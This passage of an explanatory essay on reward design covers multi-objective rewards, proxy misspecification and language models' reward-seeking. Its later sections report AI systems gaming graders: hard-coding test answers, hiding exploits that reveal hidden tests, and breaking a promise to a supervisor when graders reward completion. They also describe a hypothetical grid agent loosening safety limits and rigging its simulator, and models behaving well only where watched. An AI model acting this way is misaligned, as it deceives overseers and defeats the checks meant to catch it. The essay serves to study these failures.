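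How much this matters depends on whether the owner cares about each evening or only the long-run average. A robot that tosses a coin each evening to choose between full power and standby averages 5 for cleaning and 5 for quiet, which beats half power on both. If only the averages matter, the owner has no reason to choose half power. But an owner with a baby may want every evening to be tolerable, and the coin toss gives no quiet on half of them.

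The second owner could score each evening by the lower of its two results, so that half power earns 4 and the other programmes earn 0. That score is still a single number, which the designer could give as a reward at the end of the evening. The dent therefore rules out weighted sums, which are what Silver and colleagues offered, but not every scalar reward. However, maximising the lower result may require memory. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can repeatedly choose a point of either of two rewards and wants to do as well as possible on the worse one. Its best choice may depend on how much of each it already has, whereas an ordinary Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past.

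### Strict priorities

Lexicographic priority considers a second objective only when options tie on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. An owner might want the fewest expected accidents and consider dirt only when two policies are exactly equally safe.

No accident penalty, however large, can reproduce this ranking. Suppose an accident subtracts 1,000 points and each gram of dirt collected adds 1. A policy that adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident loses 0.01 points on average, so it scores higher overall if it collects one more gram. A larger penalty only changes how much extra dirt makes up for the risk. This is the continuity axiom again, with accidents in place of the allergic person's chocolate. Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking, except in degenerate cases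 such as when the objectives always agree or are exact opposites.

Few owners would want a robot that followed the rule exactly. Crossing a room always carries some risk, so the robot would stay in its dock however dirty the floor was. People who say that safety comes first usually mean that it should count for a great deal, which a large weight can express, or that risk should stay below some level. A weighted sum cannot express that second meaning, which is a limit like the one in the warehouse.

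### Minimums in place of a sum

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) worked out how much more a reward vector can express than a scalar when every entry has a minimum. One example has the same structure as the flat where the owner wants a different tool in each room, a goal that no scalar Markov reward can express.

Miura's solution gives each use of one tool, say suction, the pair of rewards (1, −1), and each use of the other (0, 0). The totals below use a discount factor of 0.9.

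| Kitchen | Hall | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | Brush | 0 | 0 |
| Brush | Suction | 4.7 | −4.7 |
| Suction | Brush | 5.3 | −5.3 |
| Suction | Suction | 10 | −10 |

A policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. The first minimum rules out brushing everywhere, and the second rules out suction everywhere.

The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so the designer has measured nothing new. The extra power comes from the rule that a policy must meet the minimum on each reward, so a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. If the designer added the two rewards, every policy would score 0.

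Miura proves that some vector of this kind can separate any list of acceptable policies from any list of unacceptable ones, provided that each policy always takes the same action in the same state and no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. The second condition excludes cases like the locked cellar. A single reward with a single minimum can separate the lists only if no mixture of acceptable policies matches a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the flat, a coin toss between the two acceptable policies uses each tool in each room exactly as often, on average, as a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones. A single reward therefore can't separate them but a vector can, which makes vectors strictly more expressive than scalars.

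The proof allows up to one reward for each unacceptable policy. Even an environment with four states and three actions has 81 policies that always take the same action in a given state, so the list of rewards could in principle be very long, and Miura gives no procedure for finding it. The list also only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, without identifying a best one.

A vector of rewards with minimums can fail to exclude policies that act at random. A robot that picks a tool by coin toss every minute has the same average totals as an even mixture of the two acceptable policies, so it meets any minimums that they both meet. To rule it out, the owner has to go back to adding the last tool used to the state, which makes the vector unnecessary. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares seventeen ways of stating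 objectives, including many proposed extensions of Markov reward. All have significant gaps in what they can express except a complete ranking of policies, which has none by definition.

### When priorities change

Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on dents or axioms. Suppose cleaning and quiet count equally, and a robot can take two routes through the flat. The fast route scores 12 for cleaning and 0 for quiet, and the gentle route scores 4 and 7. A robot trained on the blended reward learns only each route's average, 6 for the fast route and 5.5 for the gentle one, so it takes the fast route.

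Then the baby arrives, and quiet should now have a weight of 0.9. Under the new weights, the fast route is worth 1.2 and the gentle route 6.7. A robot that kept the separate figures can calculate this and switch routes immediately. A robot that kept only the averages, 6 and 5.5, has to learn again from new rewards, because many different pairs of figures have those averages. Vamplew and colleagues recommend learning policies for many possible weightings in advance, including ones that nobody currently wants.

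A defender of scalar reward could include the current weights in the robot's state and train the robot on a blended reward under many different weights. The robot would then also adapt quickly, but the designer must already have separate scores for cleaning and quiet to train it this way.

Separate scores also help people find out what went wrong. An agent with one objective can report only that its action had the highest expected total. If it has several, its overseers can see how much quiet it gave up, how much cleaning it gained in return, and what it would have done under other weights.

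Silver and Sutton, who wrote "Reward is enough" with two colleagues, later proposed a reward that changes with the user. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they grant that one fixed reward does not seem to suit a general-purpose assistant that people can steer. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a scalar reward. The network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network, so that a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of learning.

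This answers much of the complaint about fixed weights, since the separate signals remain available and the user influences how they combine. But the original difficulty recurs with the user's feedback, which Silver and Sutton note one could regard as a single overall reward. An assistant could raise that reward by making the user fitter, or by persuading the user that things are going well.

Silver and Sutton argue that a reward that can change is safer than a fixed one. If a system began turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources, much as people revise the targets they set each other when they notice someone gaming them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the system doesn't interfere with their feedback. Silver and Sutton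 also warn that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act alone for long periods, so the proposal relies on human supervision where they expect there to be less of it.

### Two recent tests

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested whether weighted sums miss as much in practice as the geometry predicts for multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). In their first environment, a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every move. More valuable treasure lies farther away, and the ten best trade-offs between treasure and time form a frontier that bends inwards. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with eleven weightings, from all treasure to all time in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times.

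The weighted sums found two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest and farthest treasures. Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result, can in theory find trade-offs in concave parts of the Pareto front, but it found only three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated trade-offs and needs no weights, found nine.

The eight missing policies matter less to an owner who is willing to gamble. After discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes 1 unit of time, while the farthest is worth 18.61 and takes 8.64. A coin toss between them yields 9.8 in 4.8 units of time on average. That is both more valuable and faster than one of the trade-offs in the dent, which is worth 6.78 and takes 7.46. The loss also looks small when measured by hypervolume, a standard measure of how much of the space of trade-offs a set of policies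 covers. The two extreme policies reached 97% of the maximum.

In Shah and Jeewa's second environment, which has three objectives and a frontier of unknown shape, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation. It found 12 solutions against 9 according to their table, but 14 against 11 according to their discussion. They could not run Pareto Q-learning, which had done best on the smaller problem, because its table of values would have been too large. The ranking of the other two methods depended on the environment.

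Both of those environments come with the separate rewards built in. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate reward model for each of several teachers, who picked the better of two short clips. In a simulation of a running cheetah, for example, one teacher preferred speed and the other a slow, energy-efficient gait. The teachers in the main experiments were programs, so the researchers could check the results against the teachers' true scores.

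Across four simulated tasks, LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the true scores. Agents trained on the average of the two learned rewards, or on a single reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons, made little progress. But LEMUR trains six policies, and the researchers judged it by the policy that suited each teacher best. A single policy has to satisfy both the teacher who wants speed and the teacher who wants calm, so it starts at a disadvantage.

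PbMORL, a rival method, is a fairer baseline because it also trains six policies, but it fits one reward model to the pooled comparisons. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on one task, a hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), and the two methods were within a standard deviation of each other on the other three. In a small human trial, two of the researchers made 200 comparisons each, which shows that LEMUR can work with human feedback but not how well it would work with people outside the research team.

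LEMUR also trains each of its policies on a weighted sum of the learned rewards, so it cannot find policies in a dent any better than the submarine could. Its advantage is that people can leave the choice of weights open until they pick a policy.

### Someone still has to choose

A robot can learn six policies, but it can follow only one at a time. Whatever rule picks that policy has to compare cleaning with quiet. If the rule satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a utility function represents it, which reduces the vector to a scalar. Vectors permanently expand what a designer can express only if the owner is willing to break an axiom, for example by setting a limit on average safety. Otherwise, they are useful because they let the owner postpone, revise and record the choice, which still helps a lot when the owner doesn't yet know how much a quiet evening matters.

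Vamplew and colleagues want to take the choice away from engineers, who are rarely ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for what the system does. In their "review and adjust" cycle, the agent learns a range of policies, an overseer or a stated rule selects one, and people review the results and change the selection, the rule or the list of objectives. When the agent is unsure which trade-off its overseers would want, it should ask them or shut down safely.

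The paper's own example shows that a system with several rewards can't always wait for people to choose a trade-off. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost output. The system can ask people what to do and try to shut down if nobody answers. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for that, and the system has to act on some trade-off that people can review only afterwards.

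In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem for language models, objecting that a weighted sum lets a high score for helpfulness mask a serious safety violation. They favour vector rewards with firm limits. However, they add that multi-objective methods preserve trade-offs "but not legitimacy", meaning that these methods don't settle whose trade-off should prevail.

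A pilot study tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. For example, a security expert might ask for code to analyse vulnerabilities, and a good reply would recognise the conflict and ask about authorisation. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The study didn't compare models trained on scalar and vector rewards, so it can't show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

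A vector also contains only the objectives somebody thought of. If the makers of the robot vacuum reward only cleaning, quiet and battery life, no weighting penalises scuffed walls, and every policy on the frontier may scuff them. Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to find several rewards easier to specify than one scalar that captures everything, but they accept that designers won't get the list right the first time. LEMUR removes the need to write a formula for each objective, but someone still has to choose the teachers and tell them what to look for.

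## Why do designers write down the wrong reward?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and beat the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

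The CoastRunners score was a proxy reward, which an agent optimises in place of the intended goal. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy while failing at the goal. A single number could have expressed the goal, such as a reward for finishing that shrinks with every second, so the limits of Markov rewards don't explain the boat's behaviour. The designers used the score instead because the game already supplied it.

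### Leaving something out

A reward can be wrong because it omits something people care about. Suppose a robot vacuum has 25 minutes of battery each evening, which it can use for cleaning or for slow manoeuvres that protect the walls from scuffs. The owner values both, and the first few minutes of each do the most good, so let the benefit of each be the square root of the minutes spent on it. The designer forgets the walls and rewards only cleaning.

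| Minutes cleaning | Minutes protecting walls | Designer's reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 24 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At first the reward and the owner's value rise together, so the reward looks sound. The owner does best at 12.5 minutes of cleaning, and after that every gain in reward makes the owner worse off. The last minute of cleaning adds 0.1 to the reward and takes 1 from the walls. A weak learner might never get that far, but a perfect one spends no time on the walls.

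The omission does damage because the robot's tasks share a battery. If protecting the walls took no time, the robot would have no reason to stop doing it, and the omission might never matter. The damage also depends on how bad neglect can get. If the value of the walls were the logarithm of the minutes spent on them, the owner's total would fall without limit as those minutes approached zero. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a general proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy that leaves out some of what people care about can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The result holds if each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the others.

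### Rewarding the means

An agent that gets a prize only for finishing a race learns nothing from it until it first finishes, so designers often add points for signs of progress. These can help a great deal. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird found more worms when its reward favoured trying new things. But added points can also backfire, as when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent in 1998 for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

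Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward and usually waits a long time before it can leave. It then reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

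Suppose the prize is 100 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance per step of leaving the common state. If it always moves on, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign. A full circuit now earns 105 points, or 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses a point per step by the true reward, which is the worst possible result. Even a reward of 1 for the stepping stone would make it stay.

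The general theorem describes a proxy that mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state, meaning how promising the future looks from there under the best policy:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V$$

up to a change of zero point and unit. Here β is the degree of confusion between ends and means. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, a large enough prize and a long enough wait make the agent that maximises the proxy do as badly as possible. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example, and they expect real mistakes to be messier than the formula. They think the danger is greatest where an agent can collect the big prize only rarely but can linger in an unrewarding state that leads to it.

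Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. People's judgements can produce this confusion of means with ends even when the designer is careful. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also proves that a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons will, with unlimited data, learn the value function V instead of the reward r if people compare single steps from the same state by how promising the future looks afterwards.

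A designer can make a bonus for progress harmless by taking it back when the agent loses ground, as in the runner's case, but must first recognise that the bonus rewards a means to the goal. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests listing a task's objectives and asking repeatedly why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways of saving time, so the designer should reward quick trips.

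Some objectives are hard to measure even after the designer has identified them. Shi and Knox give the example of measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but a heavy car might knock over a cyclist without much of a jolt. They recommend using several measures that are difficult to game all at once. They also note that even experts usually arrive at a reward by trial and error and still run into reward hacking.

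### Situations nobody tested

Trial and error can only correct a reward in the situations the designer tries. Suppose the makers of a robot vacuum tune its penalty for bumping into furniture in a flat with a sofa and a bed. They settle on 2 points, and the robot cleans quickly and does no harm. A customer then puts it in a room with a glass cabinet. Because the test flat had no glass, a reward with a 2-point penalty for every collision and one with a much larger penalty for hitting glass would have produced the same behaviour there. The makers couldn't have learned which one they needed by testing more in that flat.

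In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent might learn from many racing games that leaving the road carries a small penalty, and conclude that it matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. The penalty was right for the games, so the mistake is applying it elsewhere. This is why some researchers think a system should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, rather than as the goal itself.

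### Proxies that can never mislead

A cautious designer might look for a proxy that is incomplete but safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there is any pair of policies for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

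Ties are allowed. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is therefore unhackable, but useless.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, the designer can safely leave the kitchen out of the reward. Leaving out the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is safe if the things left out matter no more in total than any single thing kept in.

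The reward for the attic and bedroom is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean the attic on half of all days, while another cleans the kitchen every day. That reward gives the first robot 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either scores every policy the same or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the two rewards never disagree and neither is constant, so that they share a best policy and a worst one. By either reward, any other policy is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Say a policy matches a 60% chance of the best policy by the true reward, but an 80% chance by the proxy. A 70%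 chance of the best policy would then be better than that policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the rewards would disagree. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. A useful unhackable proxy always exists if the agent has only a finite list of policies, as when the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms. But describing a narrow task more carefully won't give a designer a reward for it that can never conflict with people's broader values.

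Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders two policies by a tiny margin, or if it undervalues an excellent policy that the agent would never discover. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. The theorem therefore shows that nearly all proxies could mislead an agent, but not how often they do.

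*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition of reward hacking from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it leaves people worse off than the reference policy would. A designer can therefore write an imperfect reward that isn't hackable, and the paper proves that its method of repairing rewards produces one.

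### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe when an extremely capable agent pursues it. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. A designer could use one to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it, but the agent may choose a method the designer would not have approved.

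They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. An agent that typed at random would be unlikely to harm the grid, because its code would probably not be accepted.

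The proof compares two baselines. One is the best result an agent can expect if it picks its policy without knowing anything about the world or what people want, which is usually about as useful as doing nothing. The other is the result when a fully informed agent maximises an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues are interested in worlds where the arbitrary goal does far more harm, and they define a catastrophe as an average result below some threshold between the two. To stay above that threshold, the designer's reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

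$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right)$$

V† is the threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the average and spread of the true reward when the agent maximises an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It grows as the safe outcomes the designer has to identify become rarer. The quantity p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If p is one in a million, most of the safe outcomes a designer could name will turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs about a million alternatives.

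If the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. But a designer may be able to identify a safe outcome without specifying all of it. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, fewer than seven bits would be enough. The theorem is therefore alarming only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, which it doesn't establish.

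The theorem also assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the rest, so learning that one flooded kitchen is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes, but still none between groups. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Finally, the result assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximises it perfectly. For an agent like that, the result is a good reason not to rely on a short list of things to reward.

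### Language models and their graders

Today's language models learn partly from graders, automated processes that score their answers, for example by running tests on their code. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set the model tasks and checked its work with hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and that these exploits revealed information about the tests. The paper also reports that METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

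A model can hack its reward in this way without having any concept of reward, as the boat did. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score highly and acts on that. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by leaving a set of tests alone because it expects a grader to notice tampering.

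Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as single quotation marks, and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, that preference influences the model more than the other party's does.

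They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three features of style and every pairing among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, behaviour changed much less between versions, which suggests that later versions weren't just better at learning from documents. The size of the increase varied, and on two of the four main tests the evidence was mixed.

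In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
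|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The late version is more honest than the early one when it believes the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest when it believes the opposite. A designer who saw only the 9% figure would badly misjudge the late version.

This is strong evidence about one training run, but not about reinforcement learning in general. The tasks were mostly short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

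Training that rewards hacking seems to increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

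A behaviour spreads during training if it is already fairly common and earns more than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for one widely used training method, with an idea borrowed from population genetics:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A$$

Here Δθ is how much a batch of training strengthens the behaviour, π (prevalence) is the share of attempts that contain it, Ā (advantage) is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The report compares its predictions with the results of 318 training runs and finds that prevalence and advantage together predict those results better than prevalence alone.

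The formula suggests why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment appears in 10% of attempts there, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of attempts in every environment, and both raise the score equally. Training in that one environment strengthens the trick ten times as fast as the reasoning. If the designer spreads the same number of attempts evenly over 100 environments, the trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning ten times as fast as the trick.

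Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it started out very rare.

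Like reward-seeking, reading instructions carefully and being good at arithmetic help across environments, so training on varied environments should strengthen useful general skills too. Whether reward-seeking becomes dominant depends on how common it is at the start and how much extra reward it gets. A model gains little by thinking about the grader instead of the task if graders reward exactly what the designers want, but it gains more if the reward contains mistakes.

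### Finding the mistake in time

Designers do find and fix many bad rewards. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat for a minute could see the problem, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. OpenAI also said that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for a range of environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. Even *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts that a designer can usually patch a reward against any particular failure after noticing it, but it argues that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

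Designers can also limit how hard a system optimises. The vacuum's owner gets 7 from a robot that cleans for 9 or 16 minutes, compared with 5 from one that maximises its reward. Developers of language models do something similar when they stop training early or penalise a model for differing too much from an earlier version. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising a well-chosen reward weakly enough can improve on an uninformed policy, even when the reward contains very little information about people's wishes. They assume only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify how weak the optimisation must be.

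The designer can't tell when to stop from the reward either, since the vacuum's reward keeps rising from 9 minutes to 25. Skalse and colleagues also point to experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The designer needs a separate check on what people care about, such as looking at the walls.

Reward-seeking makes such checks less reliable, because a model may behave well only where it expects a grader. If developers train it on the failures they catch, it may learn what graders look for without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of this from an earlier study in which several of them trained models not to deceive. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

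## What do individual people optimise, if anything?

A designer who avoided all these mistakes would still need to know what goal to write down. Economists, biologists and psychologists have suggested several things that a person might be maximising, and some think that people don't maximise anything. The designer therefore may not be able to just copy a goal that the system's users already have.

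### Expected utility

Economists often assume that people choose between gambles by maximising expected utility. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that tests this assumption.

| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First choice, risky | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Second choice, safer | 89% | 11% | 0% |
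| Second choice, riskier | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function can produce both answers. Let "nothing" have a utility of 0. Someone who prefers the certain million must satisfy

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

but someone who prefers the riskier gamble in the second choice needs 0.10u(5) to be more than 0.11u(1). Dislike of risk doesn't explain the pattern, because the contradiction arises however steeply or gently utility rises with money. The pattern violates the independence axiom, because the two options in each choice share an 89% chance of the same result ($1 million in the first choice, nothing in the second).

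Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included similar choices in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, which describes how people actually weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Researchers later put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports that the results held up for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker.

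Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from its pursuit, so someone who gives both of Allais's answers may have made a mistake in pursuing their goal, as a chess player can blunder while wanting to win. This explanation is convincing for people who change one answer once they see the arithmetic, but less so for people who keep both. They might say that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million than when they would probably have got nothing anyway.

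If regret counts as part of the outcome, the contradiction disappears, because getting nothing is now worse in the first choice than in the second. But an economist who can redescribe the outcomes after seeing the answers can make almost any choices fit the theory, including those of the person who kept swapping fruit. Expected utility therefore poorly describes how people choose between stated sums of money, and it is much harder to test as an account of the goals they would endorse on reflection.

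### Reproductive fitness

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and it has given people and other animals adaptations, such as hunger and a liking for sweetness, that led to more descendants in the past. Animals act on these adaptations whether or not they still have that effect, rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the example of saccharin, which animals seek out for its sweet taste although it contains no calories. An animal that cared only about its descendants, and understood what saccharin was, would ignore it.

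The essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues' "Reward is enough", uses birdsong to explain why a brain can't always learn from a reward for the thing that matters. Suppose a bird's brain has a circuit that judges how good its song sounds, and the bird learns from a reward signal. If better songs earn more reward, a bad singer will find practice unrewarding, although bad singers need practice most. If worse songs earn more, the bird will practise a lot and learn to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves slowly will give up.

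A desire to sing well would solve the problem, but most birds probably can't form such an abstract thought, and genes would have no easy way to pick it out in a brain. According to the essay, birds evolved two reward signals instead. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds good, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds bad.

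Survival is another goal that can't serve as a reward, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an organism whose body temperature passes 45°C can never return to normal. Animals need other signals, such as pain and fear, that arrive while they can still act.

*Reward Is Not Enough* also argues that reward can't train the whole brain. If it did, a camper who woke to find a huge spider running towards them might learn to keep their eyes shut next time, or to stop recognising spiders. The parts of the brain that perceive the world have to learn from something else, such as whether their predictions come true. As a result, a person's brain can work against their plans. A walker who knows a footbridge over a ravine is safe may still be too frightened to cross it.

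This is evidence against the idea that one reward governs everything a person learns, but fitness could still explain where people's rewards came from. The essay accepts that evolution, viewed as a learning process that maximises fitness, was enough to produce perception and language. But it calls that claim trivial and criticises Silver and colleagues for not clearly distinguishing it from a claim about learning within a lifetime.

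### Satisficing

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon concluded in 1956 that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'" (quoted in Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*). To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough and stop looking.

Satisficing can be hard to tell apart from maximising, because searching takes time. Suppose you are viewing flats, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes time you value at 2 points. If you have found a flat that scores 80, the next one has a one in five chance of beating it, by 10 points on average if it does. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore 2 points, the same as the value of the time it takes. A perfect maximiser would take the first flat that scores more than 80, and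 so would a satisficer whose standard was 80.

An experimenter could tell the two apart by deducting more points for each viewing. At 8 points per viewing, the maximiser should settle for 60, so someone who still holds out for 80 isn't maximising the score minus the deductions. But the experimenter would have to find out in advance what that person counts as good enough, because otherwise any choice could pass as satisficing.

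A designer might try to imitate satisficing by giving a reward of 1 for a good enough flat and 0 for any other. An agent that maximised this reward would still work to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, whereas a satisficer would already have stopped.

### Keeping the body in balance

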